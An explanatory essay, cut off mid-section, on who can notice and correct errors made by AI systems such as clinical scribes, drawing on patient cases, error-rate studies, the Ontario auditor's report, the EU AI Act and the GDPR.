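# Oversight when the people affected by AI errors cannot see or check them

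## Who relies on an AI output, and who bears its errors?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) requires that a person be able to monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Hospitals, courts, benefit offices and employers use such systems to draft records, score risks and rank candidates. Often a professional acts on the output, but its errors affect someone else, such as a patient, a defendant or an applicant. That person may never see the output, or may see it but be unable to tell whether it is right. Any oversight rule relies on someone to notice mistakes, so it matters a good deal who that person is.

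*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) retells the case of Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, from a report by the broadcaster ABC. At her first appointment with a urologist, Green agreed to let him use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and turns it into a clinical note or letter. After surgery for kidney stones, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor. According to the letter, she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain some earlier bleeding around the kidney. She had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time, and she feared that a mention of illegal drugs might harm her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not find out how the claim had got in.

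If Green had not read the letter and the insurer that pays her compensation had asked for her file, a claims handler would have found a letter recording drug use, signed by a specialist, and could have cut her payments. No insurer did this to Green, but it could happen without anyone behaving unusually. The handler would have no reason to doubt the letter and probably would not know that software had drafted it. *Introducing*, a guide for clinicians from the medical university UTHealth Houston, describes the AI scribe as essentially "invisible to the payers", meaning the insurers.

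The closest case to the altered story is an anonymous Reddit post reported in MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026). The writer, a physician assistant on medical leave with a serious illness, found that AI notes from their own appointments gave wrong dates for the onset of symptoms and recorded acute problems as chronic, pre-existing ones. Other clinicians then copied the mistakes into later notes. The writer was dealing with short-term disability and complained that the record was now under scrutiny and that the errors were "creating so many hurdles". This is one person's unconfirmed account, and it doesn't mention any refusal of benefits.

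Such a case involves several parties. The *developer* is the company that built the scribe, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, here the clinic. The urologist is an *intermediary*, a professional who receives the output and acts on it. The family doctor and the claims handler become intermediaries too, each further from the original conversation. Green is the *affected person*. The *verifier* is whoever is supposed to notice that an output is wrong, which is a role rather than a separate person. In this case the urologist was supposed to check the output, but Green ended up doing it.

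Nolan (2025) investigated a similar case in London in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. A healthy man in his twenties was invited to an eye screening for diabetics and assumed it was an administrative error. At a routine blood test already booked for the next day, a nurse asked about the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes. He then requested his full records. An entry attributed to Annie, a tool from the developer Anima Health, listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". He had actually gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The deployer, a general practice, did have a verifier, a staff member whose job was to review such summaries. This person had spotted the mistake and written a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original.

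### Not seeing, and not being able to judge

Two obstacles can keep an affected person from catching an error. The first is that they never see the output, because it sits in a file, a dashboard or a letter between professionals. Neither patient had seen the errors until chance or curiosity led them to read their records. Once they looked, they needed no expertise, because he knew whether he had diabetes symptoms and she knew whether she took mushrooms, both better than any doctor.

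The other obstacle is that people may be unable to check an output even when they can see it. If Green's letter had contained a wrong reading of her scan instead of a wrong claim about her habits, she could not have found the error by reading it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term *credence goods* for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compares these with older categories of goods. Buyers already know what petrol is and where to get it, they can inspect clothes before purchase, and they learn the quality of a wine by drinking it.

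A customer may never learn whether a car repair was needed. The mechanic says that the gearbox needs replacing and replaces it, and the car runs, but it might have run just as well with the old gearbox. The customer relies on the same expert for the diagnosis and the repair, and cannot tell from a working car whether the diagnosis was honest. In an earlier review, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) remarked that the customer still worries after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

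Many AI outputs are credence goods for the people they concern, meaning that those people cannot judge the quality of the output even after experiencing its effects. A rejected job applicant cannot find out whether the ranking behind the rejection was sound. Neither can the recruiter, who never learns how the candidates at the bottom of the list would have done the work. Being a professional is not enough by itself to make someone able to check an output. The urologist could check the letter better than the recruiter could check the ranking because she had been in the room and could compare the letter with what she had heard.

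The analogy has limits. The car owner knows that she has bought a repair, chose the garage, and can take the car to another one, whereas people affected by an AI system usually choose neither the system nor its developer. The economic literature is also mostly about fraud, but a scribe can get a fact wrong without any motive. The kind of remedy that economists have studied does carry over. In a later review of the field, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss liability, verifiability, reputation, competition between experts, and the separation of diagnosis from treatment, none of which requires the customer to have the expert's knowledge.

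### What a verifier needs

A person can catch and correct an AI error only if five things hold:

1. The person knows that AI produced or shaped the output.
2. The person sees the output and the inputs behind it.
3. The person is able to judge them.
4. The person has a reason to look.
5. The person has the power to get a correction.

The five-part list is a way of organizing this discussion, and no statute or standard sets it out. It resembles the definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which counts an overseer as effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The five-part list splits that knowledge into knowing,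 seeing and judging, because affected people can lose it at any of these points and each loss needs a different remedy. For example, a patient who has been told about the scribe may still not have the letter, and having the letter would not enable her to read a scan.

None of the five conditions corresponds to self-control, and the London case shows why that omission matters. The reviewer knew about the tool, saw the summary, recognised the error in it, and had both a duty to check it and the power to correct it, but the false version still went into the record. The five conditions are therefore necessary for catching and correcting an error, but not sufficient.

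The table applies them to six people: a doctor and a patient with an AI-drafted note, a judge and a defendant with a software risk score, and a recruiter and an applicant with an automated ranking. Each entry is a judgement about the person's usual position, leaving aside any legal rights that would improve it.

| | Knows AI was used | Sees output and inputs | Can judge them | Has a reason to look | Can get a correction |
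|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes, and was present at the visit | Mostly, while memory is fresh | Moderate; checking costs time | Yes, by editing the note |
| Patient | If someone tells her | Only if she obtains the note | Facts about herself, yes; medical reasoning, seldom | Strong, once she suspects an error | Only through the clinic |
| Judge | Usually | The score; seldom its workings | The case, yes; the statistics, seldom | Moderate; a wrong score costs the judge little | Yes, by giving the score no weight |
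| Defendant | Not always | Partly, through a lawyer | Own history, yes; the score, only with an expert | Very strong | Only by persuading the court |
| Recruiter | Yes | The ranking; seldom the applications at the bottom | Partly; never sees rejected candidates at work | Weak, if the shortlist looks good | Yes, by reopening an application |
| Applicant | Seldom | Seldom | Own CV, yes; the ranking, no | Strong, but other jobs compete for the effort | Only through the employer |

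Nobody in the table comfortably meets all five conditions. The doctor comes closest, but is weakest on having a reason to look. Clinics adopt scribes largely to save time, and carefully checking every line uses up some of the time saved. Fear of a lawsuit does give the doctor a reason to check. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) links hard-to-detect documentation errors to medical mistakes and litigation. But that fear applies mainly to errors that could injure a patient. A wrong onset date may matter a great deal to a disability claim without affecting treatment, so the doctor can skim past the line that matters most to the patient.

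The patient, the defendant and the applicant have a motive to find and correct errors, but they lack access, and even with access they could not change anything without an institution's consent. Errors also become harder to correct as they spread. Green's urologist could correct her own letter, but when other clinicians have copied a false line into their notes, as happened to the physician assistant, correcting the source does not correct the copies.

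### Three kinds of error

Who can best check an AI output depends on the kind of error. The simplest kind is *wrong data about the person*, such as when the record wrongly shows Green taking mushrooms or a lender's file lists the wrong income. The affected person is usually the best check on such errors, if she sees the data.

A *wrong inference from right data* is harder to spot. A model can assign a high risk of default to a loan applicant whose circumstances warrant a low one, even though every entry in her file is accurate. She may feel sure that the estimate is wrong, but she has no false entry to point to. She needs a comparison with similar borrowers or with another model, which only the deployer has, if anyone does.

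With a *wrong rule*, the data and the inference may both be correct, and the objection is to what the deployer does with them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the example of a school that uses software to detect cheating. A student might argue that the school should not penalise the use of generative AI in exams at all, or that its threshold for accusing students allows too many false accusations. A threshold can harm people even when the model works perfectly. If a lender refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is below 80 percent, then among applicants whose chance is 75 percent it turns away three who would have repaid for each one who would not. Anyone who finds that ratio unacceptable is objecting to the lender's rule.

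People affected by an AI system may also be unable to detect a poor choice of what to predict. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions systems that use health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Such a system underestimates the needs of a very sick patient whose past costs were low, and she could check every figure about herself without finding the fault. Finding it requires looking across many patients and asking whether costs were the right thing to measure.

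A wrong inference can also become wrong data for people who use it later. In London, the tool apparently turned a document about tonsillitis into a summary about heart disease. This was a wrong inference when it reached the reviewer, but once the summary was in the record, it was wrong data for whoever sent out the screening invitations. People later in the process could no longer see the original document and had little to compare the summary with.

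### Explanation, contestation and recourse

In the altered version of Green's case, the insurer has cut her payments. This is an *adverse decision*, a decision that denies or reduces something a person sought or had. She asks why, and the insurer replies that her medical records show illegal drug use. That reply is an *explanation*, an account of why a decision was made, normally written by the deployer or, as here, by the organisation that took the decision. It may state the insurer's reasons truthfully and still rest on a falsehood.

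She could do two things with it. *Recourse* means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. In Huang and Grote's example, a rejected applicant learns that one more internship would have brought an interview, and goes and finds one. The corresponding advice for Green would be to stop taking mushrooms, which is useless because she never took them. She needs *contestation*, which means challenging the past decision as wrong so that somebody will review and reverse it. For Freiesleben and colleagues, the difference is that a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, while a person who contests it maintains that it was a mistake. Formal definitions of contestability refine this distinction, but it already matters in practice, because good advice on how to qualify next year may contain no evidence about whether this year's refusal was right.

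Contesting a decision also takes more than information. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a procedure that Lyons and colleagues had proposed earlier: the system makes a decision, the person is told of the decision and of their option to challenge it, they receive an explanation, and some mechanism lets them start a review. If an organisation supplies the explanation but not the mechanism, Green learns the reason for her loss but has no way to start a review.

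Researchers disagree about who should carry the burden. According to Huang and Grote, contestability leaves the affected person to detect the error, whereas developers and decision-making authorities must show that the model as a whole is reliable. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* places the burden of proof on the operator of the AI system, who should have to show that the contested decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because noticing an error and proving one are separate tasks. Even if a rule makes the insurer prove that its decision was sound once Green objects, she cannot object to a line that she has never read.

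## Who notices the errors, the professional or the person concerned?

Most oversight rules give the task of noticing errors to the intermediary. The best-known example is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, whose duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the Act's term for the developer) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of" *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong.

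These provisions cover three of the five conditions for a verifier fairly well: seeing the output, judging it and having the power to act. They give the overseer little reason to look, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to count the errors overseers catch. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The affected person has no part in this oversight, and her rights to see and challenge a decision come from other provisions.

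Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names, and the Act's legislative history does not explain why. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of the bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A hospital, for instance, decides how many patients a doctor sees in a morning, and the company that built the software cannot change that. Knowing about the bias is also weak protection by itself. A doctor may know that people over-trust software and still not know which line of the note in front of her is wrong.

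### Can people do what the rules ask of them?

Ben Green (2021), a professor of public policy, thinks professionals mostly cannot notice the errors. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are unable to do the oversight the policies assign to them, and the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem legitimate while letting vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

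Suppose that a benefits agency buys an unreliable scoring tool and makes the purchase acceptable to critics by promising that a caseworker will check every score. The caseworker has dozens of scores to check and no way to recompute them, so she approves nearly all of them. When a wrong score costs a family its payments, the agency can blame the caseworker, and the vendor can reply that its tool only made a recommendation. Without the promise, the critics might have stopped the purchase, and the family would have been better off. Green gave the *Financial Times* a more everyday reason for such failures, which is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (repeated in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

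He proposes a remedy he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

The fullest recent reply comes from Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. They acknowledge that overseers can miss wrong outputs and introduce biases of their own, and that a badly designed arrangement may make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. But they treat these as failures of design. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people, who must be given training and time. They also divide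 it into several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain the model. In their example, the compliance officer acts on what patients report, so the people affected also provide evidence for oversight.

Other researchers hope to improve oversight through the interface the overseer uses. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* examines how a user interface can support effective oversight, on the view that reducing automation is unnecessary.

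This reply is closer to Green's position than it looks. Green objects to policies that place an individual next to an algorithm and assume that the individual will cope, and Gaube and colleagues do not defend such policies either. The two sides still disagree about who has to prove what, and when. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has evidence that its overseers can do the job. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, which nobody can observe until oversight has begun. Both approaches require someone to find out how many errors the overseers catch.

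### The doctor who signs the note

Doctors are well placed to notice errors in AI-drafted clinical notes. The doctor took part in the conversation that the note describes, the draft is fairly short, and she is answerable for what she signs. If doctors still miss many errors, recruiters and judges will probably miss more, because they have far less to compare an AI's output against.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for four types of error. An *omission* is something missing from the draft that the physician would have included. A *hallucination* is something nobody said. An *accidental inclusion* is something that was said but does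 not belong in the note or belongs to someone else, such as a spouse's anxiety medication in the patient's list. *Bias* is wording or selection that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group. The physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Notes affected, of 356 | Rated mild to moderate (1–3) | Rated serious (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
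| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be rated serious (22 percent against 11). One draft wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which nobody had planned. Serious errors appeared in 19 notes, or 5.3 percent.

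The physicians were judging drafts of their own notes, so the survey included only the errors they noticed. If a physician missed an invented date, the note was recorded as having no errors. The hospital had also asked these physicians to look for errors, whereas a doctor clearing her notes at the end of a clinic has no such prompt. However, the vendor's data offer some evidence that these physicians were careful. They had no concerns about 68 percent of the notes they rated, yet in a separate set of 960 notes they left only 14.9 percent unedited. They evidently gave most drafts some attention, including many with no error worth reporting.

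Studies that compare AI notes with human ones disagree. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, gave audio recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was especially large for a visit about acute low back pain, for which the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, Federal Practitioner reports.

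Some of the recordings were deliberately hard, with background noise or speech through a mask, and the clinicians were not writing under the pressure of a real clinic. By contrast, AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a smaller study in an outpatient setting. Across 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes did better on thoroughness and organisation but slightly worse on accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. This suggests that a busy doctor's own note is an imperfect standard for judging a scribe. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, which has a poor record for consistency. In an earlier study of emergency notes, the correlation between two raters' scores for the same note was only 0.07.

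### How many notes contain an error?

Counting particular errors avoids the problem of overall scores but has a different one. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The consultations came from recordings with actors, an existing research collection, and scenarios written for the study, and none involved a real patient. An AI model searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different companies then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, representing perhaps 265 distinct errors, because several searches often found the same one. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3 percent)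 had at least one remaining finding.

The researchers then took a fifth of the notes, carrying 1,295 candidates, and changed how strictly the reviewer judged them.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld, of 1,295 | Notes with an upheld error, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, told to reject if defensible | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, told to reject if defensible | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
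| Both models, with a third to break ties | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Every row covers the same notes and candidate errors, but depending on the reviewer, either about a quarter of the notes or nearly all of them contain an error. Fox and colleagues do not regard either figure as the true rate. A hospital that reads "31 percent" or "5 percent" in a brochure can't interpret the number without knowing the method used to obtain it.

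The strict count may be too low. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed a total of 13 candidate errors that the AI panel had rated important and then rejected. They did not know which items these were, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors. But they accepted nearly everything else too. One judged 29 of 30 items genuine, and the other 16 of 16. Fox and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether almost all the flags were right or whether clinicians who are asked to check flags tend to accept them, which would be a form of automation bias.

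The design also pushes up the share of notes with an error, because the scribes had no patient records and invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital's own system might have supplied. Without these invented details, the share falls from 31.3 to 24.8 percent.

### A government that relied on the doctor

In Ontario, Canada, the procurement agency Supply Ontario approved 20 scribe vendors from which doctors and hospitals could buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes tests in which every vendor received the same two simulated recordings and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, including a statement that the doctor had found "no masses" when nobody had mentioned any. Seventeen missed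 key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

The vendors won approval anyway, because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, while a domestic presence in Ontario counted for 159. A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still passed. The test conditions were also not demanding. The vendors produced their notes offline and sent them in, so they could have run the recordings several times and picked the best result.

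Ontario's main protection against these errors was therefore the doctor. OntarioMD, one of the bodies involved in the procurement, issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended requiring this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed to study whether that was feasible, but refused to give accuracy more weight in future scoring. Requiring confirmation would at least make clear who is responsible for checking the notes. But a doctor can tick a box without reading the note carefully, and Ben Green's objection applies because the province relies on doctors' checks to justify buying inaccurate tools, yet has never measured how well those checks work.

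Canadian doctors defending the scribes told Wendy Glauser, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, that the tools are accurate when combined with a physician's review and that they free up time for patients. This may well be true for those doctors, but the accuracy they describe depends on their review, which takes up some of the time the tools save. TechTarget carried a warning that employers who expect scribes to make clinicians more efficient may give them more work and less protected time for checking.

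### What the signer is likely to miss

All these error counts concern drafts, so they do not measure how many errors survive the doctor's review, which is what matters to the patient. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon who has studied scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on the edited note that goes into the chart. Fox and colleagues likewise state that they did not measure what a signing clinician catches. To test automation bias directly, researchers could plant known errors in draft notes and count how many of them doctors remove before signing. Without such a test, we have to infer the answer from the kinds of error that scribes make and from what doctors do when they read a draft.

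Some errors leave something in the draft that the doctor can check. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, and the draft halved the dose by leaving out the "two". A doctor who reads that line can compare the dose with what she prescribed, though she may still miss the error.

Suppose the patient has answered a question about allergies and the draft leaves the answer out. Nothing in the draft is false, so to find the gap the doctor must recall the conversation independently of the note and consider whether each thing that was said should be there. That is much of the work of writing the note herself, which she got the scribe to avoid. The draft may even make the conversation harder to remember, because she now has a fluent account of the visit in front of her. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia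 University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

Reviewers who have a full transcript also find omissions hard to establish. Fox and colleagues' AI panel upheld 32.2 percent of the candidate errors about doses and measured values and 24.6 percent of those about fabricated content, but only 6.1 percent of the omissions. A reviewer can check a dose by looking it up, but to call something an omission, the reviewer must judge what belongs in that kind of note and read the whole note in case the fact appears under another heading. When the more lenient of the panel's two models re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, it found the supposedly missing fact elsewhere in the note in ten of them.

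This may explain why studies disagree about what share of errors are omissions. Earlier audits found that omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors in AI-drafted notes, whereas Fox and colleagues found 23.1 percent. That share depends on how many other errors a reviewer counts. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 percent of notes and Taylor and colleagues in 18 percent, which is close for two studies with such different methods.

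A scribe works from sound, so it also cannot record findings that the doctor does not say aloud. If she feels a swelling and says nothing, the finding will be missing from the draft. Only she can add it, and she has to remember to do so.

Other errors are easy to see but give the doctor little reason to care. When patients described the timing of their symptoms loosely, two of the scribes turned the description into a calendar date. In one note, "last December" became December 2025, although the age the patient had given contradicted that date. The AI panel upheld 44 findings of such invented dates and rated only two highly important, though a separate clinical scale classed 12 of the 44 as critical. The panel also upheld 16 findings about missing plans for sick notes or time off work, such as a doctor's advice to stay at home until the problem was sorted out, and rated three highly important.

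For treatment purposes, these low ratings are often reasonable, but wrong onset dates were among the errors that troubled the physician assistant with the disability claim. A physician in the Davis pilot rated a false statement that a patient was on methadone, a drug used to treat opioid addiction, at 3 out of 5. The scale covered risk to the patient, the physician or the health system, but the physician was making a clinical judgement in the context of the visit. A patient applying for a job or contesting custody of a child might have rated the error higher.

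### What patients notice

Patients have the strongest interest in the accuracy of their medical notes, and there is good evidence that those who read them find things to object to. The largest study, *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), predates AI scribes. It reports on a survey sent in 2017 to 136,815 patients of three US health systems that let patients read their doctors' notes online. Of the 29,656 who replied, 22,889 had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors. Of these, 21.1 percent had found what they thought was a mistake, and 42 percent of that group considered it serious, including the 10 percent who considered it very serious.

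This one in five is not comparable with the one in three of Fox and colleagues, because the first figure is a share of patients, many of whom had been reading their notes for years, and the second is a share of notes. The result also can't be assumed to hold for AI drafts, which may contain different errors from the ones doctors type or copy themselves. When the Veterans study appeared in 2026, two commentators at a large Californian medical group were still calling on researchers to include patients' perspectives when assessing quality. The older survey is useful mainly for what it shows about patients checking their own notes.

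Bell and colleagues sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes in medical notes. The most common concerned diagnoses (27.5 percent), medical history (23.9 percent) and medications or allergies (14 percent). One patient was recorded as having had lung cancer, when she had actually had a collapsed lung. A person six years sober was recorded as a social drinker. In 24 reports, the note described an examination differently from how the patient remembered it, and some of these patients said it never took place. Another 24 reports concerned conversations that patients said never happened, such as a warning about the risks of an injection.

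Several of these match errors that scribes now make. Fox and colleagues upheld 42 findings in which a scribe had written up a remote consultation as though the doctor had examined the patient in person, and 20 in which it had invented advice or a patient's denial of symptoms. A patient needs no medical training to know that a doctor on the telephone did not examine her. Patients can also catch some of the omissions that doctors miss, because a patient remembers why she came, while a doctor who sees twenty people in a day has to keep all their conversations apart. One of Bell's respondents, a pianist, had made an appointment about hand pain and then read in the notes that there was none. Another had complained for months of difficulty breathing, and the notes did not mention it.

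Other errors are usually impossible for the patient to detect. She knows whether the doctor examined her, but not whether the finding was right. She cannot tell that a sensible-looking dose is wrong for someone with her kidney function, or that the note omits reasoning the doctor never said aloud. Occasionally a patient catches such an error by comparing documents. One woman was advised to end a pregnancy because a sac measured 25 mm with no sign of an embryo, but she found that the ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. She could catch this because she had both documents and only needed to compare two numbers.

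The patients who find errors are also unrepresentative of those affected by them. Compared with people who had a four-year college degree, those with a high school education or less were 43 percent less likely to report a serious mistake, and those with a master's degree or doctorate were 38 percent more likely. People who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40 percent less likely to report one than English speakers. The groups that reported fewer mistakes probably had more trouble reading their notes, or less confidence in contradicting a doctor, rather than much better notes. Sicker patients reported serious mistakes more often, and so did people who had read four or more notes, as one would expect if reading more notes gives a person more chances to find a mistake. Only 22 percent of the invited patients replied, and an institution that relied on patients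 to report errors would hear from even fewer, because asking for a correction is harder than filling in a survey.

Patients can also perceive errors where there are none. Bell and colleagues did not check the reports against the visits, and they describe all of them as perceived errors. A patient may dispute a correct diagnosis, dislike an accurate description of her drinking, or forget a warning that the doctor gave alongside frightening news. The respondent who accused a doctor of lying about having explained an injection may have been right, but the survey contains only the respondent's account. AI scribes could help here because they produce a transcript. If the clinic keeps it, people can check what was said instead of deciding whose memory to believe. Otherwise, they tend to accept the signed note by default.

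### Errors that never register

Whether scribes improve depends partly on whether their developers learn about the errors. One way to measure quality is by how much of the draft the doctor keeps. To calculate this, the vendor in the Davis pilot divided the number of words the doctor added, replaced or deleted by the number of words in the final note, and subtracted the result from one. This method yields a figure for every note without extra work from anyone, but it counts an error the doctor misses as text she was happy with.

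Suppose two clinics use the same AI scribe, and each produces 1,000 notes, of which 100 contain an error. Doctors at the first clinic take their time and correct 80 of the errors, while doctors at the second are rushed and correct 20. Judged by the number of corrections, the scribe appears four times as accurate at the second clinic, even though four times as many errors remain in its patients' records. If the first clinic later becomes as busy as the second, the vendor will see corrections fall and may conclude that its latest update improved the scribe.

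Edits are a poor guide to errors even when doctors are careful, because doctors also edit for style. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one physician to 69.3 percent for another, and the scribe's accuracy can hardly explain that spread. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words, compared with 8.3 percent in family practice, yet they reported few problems with the notes they rated. The specialist samples are small (21 notes in the editing data and 26 in the ratings), but the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if edits tracked errors. The measure also gives every word the same weight. Correcting the name of a drug in a 400-word note changes 0.25 percent of the words, far less than rewriting a clumsy paragraph.

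Asking doctors does not solve the problem. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* assessed the safety of 494 notes by surveying the clinicians who had used the scribe. They rated 86.6 percent favourably for accuracy and said that 21.1 percent needed no editing. These answers are useful, but they come from the same people who may have missed errors. Taylor and colleagues recognise this difficulty and recommend tracking the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or leave alone, since a change over time may mean that doctors have become less vigilant. This would reveal a sudden lapse, but not a kind of error that doctors have overlooked from the start.

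A better measure needs a record of the conversation that does not depend on the doctor's memory. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 study at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, collected three texts for every encounter over 28 days: the transcript, the uncorrected AI note, and the corrected note in the patient's record. An auditor can compare them to separate the errors the clinician removed from those she left in the note she signed. The count would then include errors she missed, although the auditor would still have to decide how strictly to judge the notes and could not check anything that happened without being spoken aloud.

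Patients' corrections could enter it too, but they usually arrive too late. Rebecca Green found the line about mushrooms after the urologist had sent the letter, so a measure that compares the draft with the signed version would count that line as one the urologist had chosen to keep. Her complaint could reach the developer only if someone at the clinic passed it on, like the patient reports that reach the compliance officer in the example from Gaube and colleagues.

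## What may people in the EU and the UK see and challenge?

Rebecca Green read her urologist's letter by chance, but people in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the information an organisation holds about them and, in some cases, to an explanation of how a machine reached a decision. These rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

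Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a *right of access* to their personal data. Anyone can ask a *controller* whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in the cases discussed here is usually the deployer. The first copy is free, the controller normally has a month to answer, and the person need not give a reason. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient wanted his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that he could have a free copy even though his purpose had nothing to do with data protection.

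Article 16 then requires the controller to correct inaccurate data. If a record contains an invented diagnosis, these two rights may be all the patient needs, whether a person or a program wrote the entry. They are much less help to someone whose data are accurate but whose score is wrong.

### When no human takes the decision

The important provision for that person is Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. The controller has to give this information only for decisions that fall under Article 22.

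Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

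Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a lender's software rejects an application and nobody reviews it, the applicant can demand an explanation and have a member of staff reconsider. If a loan officer checks the software's recommendation against the file and agrees with it, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses both rights. In effect, the law treats the officer as the safeguard. Guidance from the European data protection authorities requires the officer's involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the officer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. But the applicant receives the same refusal letter whether or not the review meets that standard, and she cannot tell from it how long the officer spent on her file.

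### Scores that somebody else acts on

Decisions are also harder to challenge when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

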